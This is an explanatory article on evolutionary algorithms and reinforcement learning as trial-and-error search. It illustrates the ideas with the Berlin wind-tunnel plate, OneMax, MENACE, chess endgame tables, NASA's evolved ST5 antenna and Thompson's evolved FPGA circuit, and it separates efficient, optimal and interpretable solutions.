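# Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning as search: why learned solutions can work well without being optimal or understood

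## Searching for a solution instead of writing one

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for finding solutions by trial and error. In ordinary programming, a person works out how to do a task and writes down the steps. With these methods, the person instead writes a way to score attempts, and the computer makes many attempts and builds on the ones that score well. Engineers have used evolutionary algorithms to shape antennas and design circuits. Reinforcement learning has produced strong players of chess and backgammon, and it is now part of the training of language models. Solutions found in these ways can be very good without being the best possible, and without anyone knowing why they work.

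### The loop

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning run the same loop. The computer proposes a candidate solution, such as a shape, a circuit or a list of numbers, and scores it. It then proposes new candidates, favouring whatever scored well, and repeats until time runs out or the score is good enough. Evolutionary computation researchers call the score fitness, and reinforcement learning researchers call it reward.

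In one of the earliest examples, in June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and searched for the shape with the least drag. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes their procedure. They changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by a little, then kept the new setting if it was no worse than the old one and otherwise went back. This worked better than two more orderly methods from numerical mathematics, one that adjusted a single variable at a time and one that followed an estimate of the slope. Rechenberg (2000), one of the students, recalls that the plate started as a zigzag and was flat for all technical purposes after 300 generations, or rounds of the procedure. Later runs needed about 200. The slight curve that remained added no drag he could measure.

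The students chose a representation, a score and a rule for variation. The representation was the angles of the joints, which defined the search space, the set of all candidates the representation can express. The score was the drag, and the rule for variation was to make small random changes. The students did not specify that the plate should be flat, although everybody in the room knew that flat was the answer. Critics criticized the experiment because its result was so simple, and Rechenberg responded by changing the direction of the air flow and running it again.

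These three choices still determine much of the result in advance. Searching cannot turn a jointed plate into a teardrop, because a teardrop is not in the search space. The designer leaves out the method, which a programmer would normally have to supply.

### Eight bits by hand

A small problem makes the loop easier to follow. Each candidate is a string of eight bits, so the search space holds 2⁸ = 256 strings, and the score is the number of ones. Theorists call this problem OneMax. Each step flips one bit, picked at random, and keeps the new string if it scores no worse. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) defines this method as randomised local search. Here is a run that starts from 01001010, which scores 3.

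| Trial | Current string | Bit flipped | New string | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01001010 | 4th | 01011010 | 4 | keep |
| 2 | 01011010 | 2nd | 00011010 | 3 | go back |
| 3 | 01011010 | 8th | 01011011 | 5 | keep |
| 4 | 01011011 | 1st | 11011011 | 6 | keep |
| 5 | 11011011 | 5th | 11010011 | 5 | go back |
| 6 | 11011011 | 3rd | 11111011 | 7 | keep |

The string fills up with ones because the program compares scores and rejects every change from one to zero. The program contains no explicit rule that zeros should become ones.

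This was a lucky run. One zero remains, in sixth place, and each trial has a one in eight chance of hitting it, so the last point will take eight more trials on average, which is longer than the whole run so far. With *i* zeros left, the chance of an improvement is *i*/8 and the average wait is 8/*i* trials. Starting from five zeros, the expected total is 8/5 + 8/4 + 8/3 + 8/2 + 8/1, or about 18 trials.

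The number of trials measures how much work the search takes, and *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) uses the same measure, counting the candidates that an algorithm produces and evaluates before it reaches its goal. The search here takes eighteen trials on average, far fewer than the 256 needed to try everything. The final point accounts for eight of the eighteen, so stopping at a score of seven saves nearly half the expected trials. That is a strong reason to stop early on a real problem, where one trial may mean an hour in a wind tunnel.

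If the search reaches 11111111, it has found an optimal string, meaning that no candidate in the search space has a better score. We know this because a string of eight bits cannot contain nine ones. The program has no access to that proof, so it will keep flipping bits and flipping them back until someone stops it. A long run without improvement does not show that a candidate is optimal. That requires a proof like this one or a check of every candidate.

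To see why, suppose 00000000 now scores 9 and every other string scores as before. A search that has climbed to 11111111 is stuck there, because each of its eight neighbours has seven ones and scores worse. The string has become a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better candidate exists elsewhere.

One remedy is to allow larger jumps. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (2017) compares the one-bit search with a version that flips each bit independently with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the string. The second version can get from any string to any other in a single step, so it is guaranteed to find the best one eventually. But in the altered problem it must flip all eight bits at once, which has a chance of (1/8)⁸, or one in 16,777,216, per trial. The guarantee has little practical value here, because checking all 256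 strings would be far quicker.

Hans-Paul Schwefel, another of the Berlin students, ran into the same problem in his 1965 diploma thesis. His search moved in discrete steps and stopped at points where all the nearest settings were worse, while the improvements were further away than its random changes were likely to reach. This led to the use of continuous variables, with changes drawn from a bell curve. Most later evolutionary algorithms keep a population of candidates instead of one, and many combine two parents into an offspring, but the loop is the same.

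### When the candidate is a way of behaving

Reinforcement learning is a search for a way of acting. MENACE, a machine that Donald Michie described in the early 1960s, shows all the parts of this search. It was made of matchboxes and played noughts and crosses.

The agent is whatever acts, here the whole collection of boxes. A situation is what the agent faces at a given moment, here a position on the board, and Michie had one matchbox for each position. An action is a move. Each box held coloured beads, with one colour for every move possible in that position, and the operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each situation, here the contents of all the boxes together. An episode is one game, from the empty board to the result. The reward came after each game, when Michie added beads to the boxes used if the result was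 good and removed beads if it was not. Moves that had led to good results became more likely, without Michie having to say which moves were good.

Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, too many to give each one a box. Modern systems instead use a neural network as the policy, so a candidate is one setting of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. The formulas for adjusting the weights vary, but they serve the same purpose as the beads.

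An evolutionary algorithm can also search for a policy. It plays many games with each policy, keeping the policy fixed, and scores it only by the number of wins. Reinforcement learning also uses the record of which actions the agent took in which situations, which often makes the search more efficient.

The two fields developed separately. Beyer and Schwefel trace evolutionary computation to work in the 1960s by Ingo Rechenberg and Schwefel in Berlin, who developed evolution strategies; John Holland in Ann Arbor, who developed genetic algorithms; and Lawrence Fogel in San Diego, who worked on evolutionary programming. Reinforcement learning took its central idea from animal psychology, particularly Edward Thorndike's observation that animals tend to repeat responses that are followed by satisfaction. Alan Turing sketched a machine based on this principle in 1948. By the 1970s most researchers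 had turned to learning from labelled examples, and the modern field dates from work that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto began at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the end of that decade.

### Efficient, optimal, interpretable

A solution found by search can work well even if it is far from the best possible and no expert knows how it works. Efficiency, optimality and interpretability are different properties. A solution is efficient if it achieves much with few resources, not counting the trials needed to find it. It is optimal if no candidate has a better score. It is interpretable if a person understands it well enough to say why it works and to predict when it will fail.

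Chess shows the difference between a solution known to be optimal and one that works well. When few pieces remain, a computer can start from the final positions and work backwards, move by move, until it has the result of perfect play for every position. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this technique, called retrograde analysis, and the databases it produces. The results are optimal because the computer has checked every possibility. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that ordinary chess programs find strong moves in any position but usually can't guarantee anything about them.

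The tables are very large. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) gives 7.05 gigabytes for all endings with five pieces and 1.2 terabytes for six. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (Janičić, Marić and Maliković, 2018) gives around 140 terabytes for seven. Each extra piece therefore multiplies the size by a hundred or more.

Endgame tables are also no help to anyone who wants to learn how to play. In one seven-piece position, the winning side needs 545 moves to force mate against the best defence. The table gives each move but no reason for it, and the correct moves in such endings can look artificial even to good players. Janičić and colleagues call tables of this kind "completely useless for human players".

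Because we know how the computer built the table, we know why the table as a whole works, and that is an excellent reason to trust it. But this knowledge doesn't explain why a rook should move to a particular square, and it gives a player nothing to use in positions outside the table.

The chess ending of king and rook against king is an example of the opposite case. Janičić and colleagues study a strategy for it with seven rules, of which the player follows the first that applies. The first rule is to give mate, and the second is to make a move that allows mate on the next one. The third is to use the rook to shrink the rectangle in which the black king can move, as long as the rook stays safe. The fourth is to bring the white king closer. The remaining rules deal with waiting moves and with getting the rook out of trouble. The third rule alone covers 116,504 of the 175,168 positions with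 White to move, about two thirds, and a beginner can see the point of it.

A computer-assisted proof shows that the strategy always wins, in at most 33 moves. It is still not optimal, because the third rule accepts any safe move that shrinks the rectangle, while according to the paper the largest reduction leads to mate faster. A player who follows the rules can therefore take longer than necessary to win. But the proof extends to square boards of any size above three by three, whereas a table for the ordinary board has no entries for a nine-by-nine board.

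The seven rules are concise as well as clear, but something can be clear without having any other merit. The zigzag plate in Berlin, for example, had a lot of drag, and anyone could have explained why.

A solution can also be efficient without being understood or known to be optimal, and the Berlin group produced an example soon after the plate. They used the same two rules to shape a nozzle for very hot water, part of which flashes into steam on its way through. They represented the nozzle as a row of diameters at fixed distances, and the search could also duplicate or delete sections, so the length could change too. Such a nozzle is efficient in the sense above if it is good at turning the water's energy into a fast jet. The search produced a very odd-looking shape that worked unexpectedly well. Beyer and Schwefel call it "perhaps optimal", but nobody had proved that it was. It also took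 some time before anyone understood the supersonic mixture of water and steam that made the shape work. The nozzle itself was the same before and after, so whether a solution is interpretable depends partly on what people have found out about it, and that can improve years later, or never.

The experimenters kept a new nozzle when it measured no worse than the one before. This test compares only two nozzles, so it doesn't show how close either is to the best possible design or how easily an engineer could explain its shape. An experimenter who wants a simple solution has to add a numerical measure of simplicity to the score. Establishing that a solution is the best requires a separate proof that nothing better exists.

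## A spacecraft antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm

The Berlin students worked on one nozzle at a time, whereas engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center in California bred a whole population of candidates to design a radio antenna for Space Technology 5. NASA launched this mission of three small satellites on 22 March 2006 to test new equipment. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who did the work, wrote in a conference paper later that year that the antenna was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It looks like a bent paper clip, and it worked for the whole mission.

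### What the antenna had to do

Each satellite was about half a metre across and had two antennas, one on top and one underneath, for communicating with a 34-metre dish on the ground. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the main requirements.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
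| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| Gain | at least 0 dBic from 40° to 80° away from straight up, all the way round |
| Standing wave ratio | below 1.2 when transmitting, below 1.5 when receiving |
| Size | less than 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | less than 165 g |

Gain is how strongly an antenna sends or receives in a given direction. The unit dBic compares it with an imaginary antenna that radiates equally in all directions, so 0 dBic means equally strong and 3 dBic means about twice as strong. The standing wave ratio describes how well the antenna matches the line that feeds it. At a ratio of 1, the antenna reflects no power back into the line. At 1.2 it reflects just under 1%, and at 1.5 it reflects 4%.

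According to Lohn and colleagues, the hard part was getting both a wide beam and a wide range of frequencies with circularly polarised waves (waves whose electric field rotates as they travel).

### Writing an arm as a program

The engineers had designed wire antennas before, and they decided in advance that this one would have four identical arms, each turned 90° from its neighbours. So the algorithm only had to design one arm. The team tried two encodings, or ways of describing an arm so that a computer can alter it.

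One encoding was a small drawing program, modelled on the programming language Logo, in which a "turtle" draws lines as it moves. The command forward(length, radius) adds a straight piece of wire in the current direction and moves to its far end. The commands rotate-x, rotate-y and rotate-z turn the current direction about the corresponding axis without adding wire. Every arm starts at the top of a feed wire 0.4 cm high, pointing straight up.

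Here is a made-up program of four commands. Lengths are in centimetres and angles in radians, so 1.571 is a quarter turn.

| Command | What happens | Position (x, y, z) | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | the feed wire is in place | (0, 0, 0.4) | up |
| rotate-y(1.571) | quarter turn | (0, 0, 0.4) | sideways, along x |
| forward(1.0, 0.032) | adds 1 cm of wire | (1, 0, 0.4) | sideways, along x |
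| rotate-y(−1.571) | quarter turn back | (1, 0, 0.4) | up |
| forward(0.5, 0.032) | adds half a centimetre of wire | (1, 0, 0.9) | up |

The computer then makes three more copies of the arm, turned by 90°, 180° and 270°. The result is shaped like a grappling hook with four upright prongs, and would probably be a poor antenna. Other programs can produce the same shape, for example by replacing the single turn of 1.571 radians with three consecutive turns of 0.524.

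A command can also have two successors. The wire then forks, and each branch continues with its own commands. Such a program is a tree, and it can grow to any length.

The other encoding was a list of twelve numbers, three coordinates for the end of each of four straight pieces of wire. An arm encoded this way could not fork or have more than four pieces.

The choice of encoding affects the search even when two encodings can describe the same wire. Changing one number in the list moves only one joint, while changing an early rotation in a drawing program swings all of the wire that comes after it. Which antennas are local optima therefore depends partly on which designs are a small change apart in the encoding.

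### From one generation to the next

The computer starts with a population of random arms, builds each antenna in simulation and scores it. It then makes a new generation in three steps.

The first is selection, the choice of which antennas become parents. A common method is the tournament. Hornby (2006), in *ALPS*, used tournaments on a problem closely related to the satellite antenna problem. His program drew seven antennas at random from a population of 1,000, and the best of the seven became a parent. A mediocre antenna can win if the other six are worse, so the population keeps some variety. His program also copied the 30 best antennas unchanged into the next generation. This is called elitism, and it keeps good designs from being lost by chance.

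Recombination then makes an offspring from two parents. With drawing programs, the computer usually replaces a branch of one parent's tree with a branch from the other's, so an arm might start like one parent and end like the other. With lists of numbers, it mixes the parents' coordinates.

Mutation makes random changes, like the bit flips in OneMax. Here it might alter an angle, lengthen a wire or insert a command.

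For the drawing programs, Lohn and colleagues used a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 50%. That rate probably means mutation produced half of the new programs and recombination the other half, as in Hornby's later version. For the lists, they used a population of 50 and kept half of it each generation. The mutation rate was 1%, and each mutation added a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of the allowed range.

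The list version stopped after 100 generations, or earlier if the best score had not improved for 40 generations or the average score had not improved for 10. This rule saves computer time, but it stops the search whether the population has found the best antenna or is stuck on a worse one.

The initial design took about ten hours on 120 personal computers, according to a NASA press release that SpaceNews published before the launch. In the release, project leader Jason Lohn said the software had examined millions of designs.

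### The score

For the drawing programs, the score F is a product of three terms, and lower is better:

F = vswr × gain × outlier

The vswr term comes from the standing wave ratio. Let v be the ratio at the transmit frequency. The computer replaces it with a penalised value v′:

- v′ = v + 2(v − 1.15) if v is above 1.15
- v′ = v if v is between 1.1 and 1.15
- v′ = 1.1 if v is below 1.1

The rule for the receive frequency is the same, but with 1.25 instead of 1.15. The vswr term is the product of the two penalised values.

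Suppose an antenna has a ratio of 1.30 when transmitting and 1.20 when receiving. The transmit ratio exceeds 1.15 by 0.15, and twice that excess is added to it, giving 1.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 1.60. The receive ratio stays at 1.20, so the term is 1.60 × 1.20 = 1.92. Any improvement in the transmit ratio counts three times until the ratio reaches 1.15, which is better than the required 1.2. Improvement from 1.15 to 1.1 counts once, and improvement below 1.1 does not count.

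The other two terms use the simulated gain g in about 800 directions, spaced 5° apart, from 40° away from straight up down to 90°:

gain = 1 + 0.1 × (the sum of 0.5 − g over all directions where g is below 0.5)

outlier = 1 + 0.1 × (the number of directions where g is below 0.01)

If the same antenna has a gain of −0.5 dBic in ten directions and more than 0.5 everywhere else, the gain term is 1 + 0.1 × 10 × 1.0 = 2. The outlier term is also 2, so F = 1.92 × 2 × 2 = 7.68. If a mutation then raises the gain in those ten directions to 0.2 dBic, the gain term falls to 1.3, the outlier term to 1, and F to about 2.5. The outlier term thus heavily rewards moving a direction from failing to passing.

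The required gain was 0 dBic, but Lohn and colleagues set the target in the score to 0.5 dBic to allow for errors in the simulation. NASA had also listed "desired" gains, up to 4 dBic at 90°, but the team did not use these as targets in this score.

The score for the lists was simpler. It was the sum of the squared shortfalls from a target gain of 3 dBic at the two frequencies, and it left out the standing wave ratio.

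A workshop can't bend a wire to exactly the angle in the file, and an antenna that works only at that exact angle is useless. So the computer scored each design several times, each time with small random errors in the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst result. Suppose one design scores 2.0 as drawn but 9.0 with a joint slightly off, while another scores 3.0 as drawn and never worse than 3.5. Lower scores are better, so the first design would win if both were scored only as drawn, but the second wins when the worst result counts. Antennas that evolved with these errors also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies, which the engineers had not asked for.

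### The tests and the rival antenna

All the scores came from a simulator, the Numerical Electromagnetics Code. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across and would have taken too long to simulate whole, so during the search the simulator treated the surface under the antenna as an infinite flat sheet of metal. The engineers then checked the good designs on a simulated sheet with the size and shape of the satellite's top. They built the best antenna from each encoding.

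Lohn and colleagues tested the forked antenna, ST5-3-10, in a chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center whose walls absorb radio waves. The measured standing wave ratios were slightly too high, although the researchers report that the antenna complied fully with the requirements. They attribute the high values to a mismatch in the test equipment and predict that correcting it would bring them within the limits. That is plausible, but they had no measurement showing that the antenna met this requirement.

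A contractor, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University, had used conventional methods to design an antenna for the same mission, a quadrifilar helix made of four wires wound in a spiral. Unlike the evolved antenna, the helix needs a phasing circuit, which feeds the wires slightly out of step with one another. Lohn and colleagues estimate that designing and building a first prototype took three person-months for the evolved antenna and five for the helix. The three person-months can't include writing the software, which took NASA's scientists two years, according to the press release. The evolved antenna was also a little harder to make without machines for bending and soldering the wire.

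Accounts by the same small group differ on how well the evolved antennas performed compared with the contractor's. In a 2004 entry for an award for results that compete with human work, Lohn, Hornby and Linden stated that their antenna met the mission requirements and the contractor's did not. This is true of the gain pattern, but according to the 2003 paper, the mission's managers had been willing to accept a design closer to the "desired" gains, and the contractor had aimed for those. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the antennas' performance as comparable. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) reports that both evolved antennas outperformed the contractor's helix.

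NASA flew both helical and evolved antennas. Linden and colleagues measured them in pairs on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices reached 38% efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The contractor had tuned the helix for high gain at low angles at the transmit frequency, so a comparison over all directions favors the evolved antenna.

### A new orbit

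ST5-3-10 never flew. While it was being tested for flight, the mission changed to a different launch vehicle, which would put the satellites into a much lower orbit. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic at all angles within 40° of straight up.

No antenna with four identical arms could do this, because the symmetry of the arms leaves a dead spot straight overhead. The engineers had limited the search to such antennas from the start, so a better score or a longer run would not have helped.

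They changed the search space to antennas with a single unbranched arm, because forked arms had been hard to build precisely enough. They also changed the score. The satellites would spin at about 40 turns a minute, so the signal had to stay steady all the way around, and they replaced the outlier term with one for smoothness. They also weighted the gain term separately for each angle. In the higher frequency band, for example, a shortfall 70° from straight up counted ten times as much as the same shortfall at 20°.

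Within a month of the change, the team had designed a new antenna, ST5-33-142-7, and built a prototype. The prototype passed its tests in the chamber at Goddard, and three copies of the antenna flew from 22 March to 30 June 2006.

The quick redesign is better evidence for the method than the comparison with the helix. The engineers had to work out what the new orbit required and put it into the search space and the score, but the algorithm found the new shape.

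### Good enough, but not known to be the best

The score for the drawing programs can't fall below 1.21, because the vswr term is at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and the other terms are at least 1. A design that scored 1.21 would therefore be optimal in the strict sense. But it would tie with every other design that cleared the same thresholds, including some with much higher gain, so the score alone would not make it the best antenna. Lohn and colleagues do not report what ST5-3-10 scored.

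The researchers wanted an antenna that met the requirements, not an optimal one. They say they did not compare their two algorithms with each other or with any other search method, or collect statistics over repeated runs.

ST5-3-10's winning program contains more rotations than it needs. Two are enough to point a wire in any direction, but the program has runs of up to a dozen. The extra rotations don't make the antenna worse, because they add no wire, but they show that the search had no tendency to remove unnecessary steps that didn't affect the score.

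Hornby's 2006 experiments give direct evidence that searches of this kind stop improving before they find the best design. His task was to design an antenna from a single bent wire for lower frequencies, scored in nearly the same way as the redesigned satellite antenna, with lower scores being better. He ran a standard evolutionary algorithm 20 times. Its progress had begun to level off after 100,000 designs, a typical run length, and its average score was still 153.1 after ten million. Splitting the ten million designs into 100 fresh starts lowered the average to 47.6.

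His own method brought it down to 28.7. The method regularly adds random antennas to the population and lets candidates compete only with others whose ancestry goes back about as many generations. In an ordinary population, a new design that could eventually lead to a better one loses at once to designs that have had hundreds of generations to improve. Every antenna the new method found was better than every antenna from the standard algorithm. The average of 28.7 was the best in that comparison, but combining the method with another technique for preserving variety gave 22.1, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

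Which algorithm to use remained an open question. In *A comparison of evolutionary algorithms on a set of antenna design benchmarks*, Basak and Lohn (2013) ran three evolutionary algorithms 30 times each on five test problems and one problem from a NASA satellite mission. Hornby's method did best overall, but another algorithm succeeded slightly more often on the NASA problem.

### Testing in place of explanation

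Lohn and colleagues describe ST5-3-10 as organic-looking and think expert designers would probably not have produced it. They do not say what any particular bend is for. The simulator can calculate the field around any wire, but as with the chess tables, a correct calculation does not explain why one shape is better than similar ones. The engineers could explain the dead spot overhead, which came from the symmetry they had chosen.

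The team relied on a simulator it trusted and a series of physical tests instead of an explanation of why the design worked. For an antenna this is a reasonable substitute, because the requirements fit in a short table, a test chamber can measure the gain in the directions that matter, and the wire keeps the same shape in orbit. The requirements still have to be correct, however. ST5-3-10 always had a dead spot overhead, which became a fault only when the orbit changed.

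The search depends more on the simulator than on the chamber, because the simulator scores every design and only a few are tested in the chamber. A search through millions of designs will probably find some that look good only because of errors in the simulator. The headroom in the score and the tests on real prototypes both guard against this. For this reason, Linden and colleagues recommend the method for fields that have fast and accurate simulators. Without one, researchers have to measure each candidate on real hardware, as the students in Berlin did with their plate.

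## An evolved circuit that its makers could not fully explain

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. He loaded each candidate onto the chip and measured its output. The resulting circuit did its job almost perfectly with very few components. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later worked out most of how it operated, but they could not explain how it measured time, which was the point of the task.

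### A hundred cells and no clock

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made up of a grid of small cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours, so changing the bits turns the chip into a different circuit. Thompson's chip had 64 by 64 cells, and he used a ten by ten corner.

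Each cell can compute a simple logical function, such as AND, of the signals from its four neighbours. It sends each neighbour either the result or one of the incoming signals unchanged. Eighteen bits describe a cell, so a candidate circuit of 100 cells was a string of 1,800 bits, and the search space held 2¹⁸⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁵⁴². None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

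The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which switch between a high and a low voltage. The output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other.

The task would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks, or with a suitable resistor and capacitor outside the chip, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell reacts to a change in its input in less than 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

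### A score with room for small improvements

The computer played each candidate five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. A device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst, and the score was

score = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit scores well if its average output voltage is very different for the two tones. The vertical bars mean the sign doesn't matter, so either tone can be the one that gives 5 volts.

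The constants k₁ and k₂ are 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, which differ by less than 1%. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. With equal constants, such a circuit got a small positive score because the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the search couldn't escape this local optimum.

He had also tried checking only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1, but those experiments failed. He concluded that the score has to reward very small improvements.

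The algorithm was ordinary, with the same selection, recombination and mutation as for the antenna. In each generation of 50 strings, the best string survived unchanged from the previous one and the others came from parents chosen by rank. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 volts, whatever the tone |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input |
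| 650 | mostly high for 1 kHz, still roughly a copy for 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | mostly high for 1 kHz, mostly low for 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | correct for both, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | correct for both, no spikes |

Thompson stopped the run after 5,000 generations, or 250,000 tests of about five seconds each. The experiment took two to three weeks.

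Thompson writes that some of the waveforms along the way would look absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is a handful of transistors that amplify strongly, so its output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Designers treat these two states as 1 and 0 and follow rules that keep the gates out of the range in between. His algorithm had no such rules, and the score rewarded any useful voltage.

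### Small, and close to the ceiling of its score

The score has a maximum, because the two outputs can't be further apart than a constant 5 volts and a constant 0 volts. The final circuit came close to that maximum, so we can call its behaviour nearly optimal without searching the other 10⁵⁴² strings.

Thompson found that only 32 of the 100 cells affected the circuit's behavior. He thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, though he admits that a genius designer might prove him wrong. The score didn't count cells, so a smaller circuit may well exist.

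The circuit's small size may be a by-product of mutation. Searches like this one tend to drift towards candidates that most mutations don't harm, and mutations are less likely to harm a circuit that relies on fewer cells.

### Three things that looked wrong

To find the working cells, Thompson first removed everything that had no path to the output, which was about half the circuit. A program then clamped cells at random, fixing each cell's output at 0 or 1. If the score fell, the program removed the clamp.

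Some cells had no path to the output, but the circuit got worse when Thompson clamped them. Clamping one of these cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although the result of that cell's function was not routed anywhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

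The circuit also depended on temperature. At about 31°C, its output was a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a wide margin around both tones. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the high tone began to drop out. When he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the low tone produced stray high pulses. The circuit's only time reference was the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. However, it worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C that the chip had gone through during the run.

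Finally, the circuit depended on the particular piece of silicon. When Thompson moved it to another corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same model.

All three problems come from the way Thompson tested the candidates. Every test used the same hundred cells in the same laboratory, so a circuit that relied on a quirk of those cells lost no points for it. The antenna engineers had guarded against this by scoring each design with small random errors in its shape. Thompson's tests had no comparable variation, except for any changes the weather caused in the room.

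### Taking the circuit apart

In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published an analysis of the circuit, starting from the clamped version, with only the cells that mattered. As they gradually raised the input frequency from 1 to 10 kHz, the output flickered between clear high and low levels and spent more and more time high. Since the output looked digital, they drew the circuit as a logic diagram, provisionally treating every cell as an ordinary gate.

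The diagram has three parts, A, B and C, with many feedback loops. An AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0, whatever its other input is. When the incoming square wave goes high, gates whose output no longer depends on one of their inputs in this way break every loop in A and B, one after another, and both parts stop changing within 20 nanoseconds. Part C contains one more loop, which holds the output at a constant level.

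They then found that the output changes only when the input falls from high to low. So the circuit responds to how long the high half of the wave lasts, which is 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz. A single pulse is enough, although the score did not require that. The output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

The circuit is frozen for nearly the whole pulse, but its output immediately afterwards depends on how long the pulse lasted. Something must therefore store the pulse's length, although nothing in the logic diagram is able to store it.

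Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They also connected internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes stopped the circuit working, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit still worked, and none of them changed. Pulses too short to see at the pin might still have been circulating, so they built a detector for them out of two spare cells, but it detected none.

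They also tried to copy the circuit. A computer simulation with many different time delays and stray capacitances never distinguished the tones, though it confirmed how fast the circuit freezes. They built another version from separate small chips with similar relative delays, and it didn't work either. The original circuit stored the pulse length through some property of the FPGA that neither copy reproduced.

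They learned more from the history of the run, where they found the first circuit that had responded to the frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse and then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams, because the mutations had only changed details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell ignored.

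Similar oscillations occur in part A of the final circuit. When a pulse ends, A starts to oscillate from a state that depends on the pulse's length. Parts B and C turn the resulting difference in the first 100 nanoseconds into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell simulated this step successfully, but it works only if the signals from A arrive with the right delays. The grey cells lie on or next to the paths of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells, so these cells fine-tune the delays.

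The circuit's makers could not explain why A's starting state depends on the length of the pulse. They ruled out circulating pulses, the chip heating itself, and gates hovering between 0 and 1. Their best guess was that some unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

### A guarantee without a full explanation

Each test during the run lasted about five seconds. Circuits with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly change, and a search with such short tests can't detect this.

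Thompson and Layzell concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to drift into a bad state over time. Each time the input goes high, it resets the whole circuit to the same logical state, and with these tones that happens at least a thousand times a second. They couldn't rule out drift completely, because the unexplained memory of the pulse survives the reset. Their argument also doesn't cover heat or ageing, which change the components themselves.

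Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* is harsher, and correctly says that a circuit nobody can fully understand is hard or even impossible to fully verify. But engineers often need to answer only one particular question, and here a partial explanation was enough to answer an important one.

Other popular accounts make the circuit more mysterious than it is. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gives 37 working gates, where Thompson counted 32 cells. It reports that disabling any one of the unconnected cells stopped the chip from telling the tones apart, but for some of those cells the effect was slight. It names magnetic fields as the most likely link between these cells and the rest of the circuit, whereas the later analysis points to time delays. It also says that nobody had "the foggiest notion" of how the circuit worked, which was roughly fair in 1996, but by 2007 the analysis had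 been in print for eight years.

Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey told Discover that you can't analyse how evolved robots work, and that this would push people towards attributing consciousness to them, but Thompson disagreed.

### Why the parts need not have separate jobs

Designing this circuit on paper would require equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it affects the others, and nobody can work that way. Thompson explains that engineers instead divide a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and build larger parts out of them. A clock is one such restriction because it gives every gate time to settle before its inputs change, so the designer can think in ones and zeros and ignore voltages.

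A search that scores only the output doesn't need any of this. Suppose a mutation slows down one signal, which makes two things worse and a third better. An engineer would avoid such a change because it makes the design impossible to follow, but the algorithm keeps it if the total score is good enough. As a result, we can't always say what a particular part of an evolved circuit is for. The grey cells do have a function, though an unusual one, which is to tune delays without sending any signal to the rest of the circuit.

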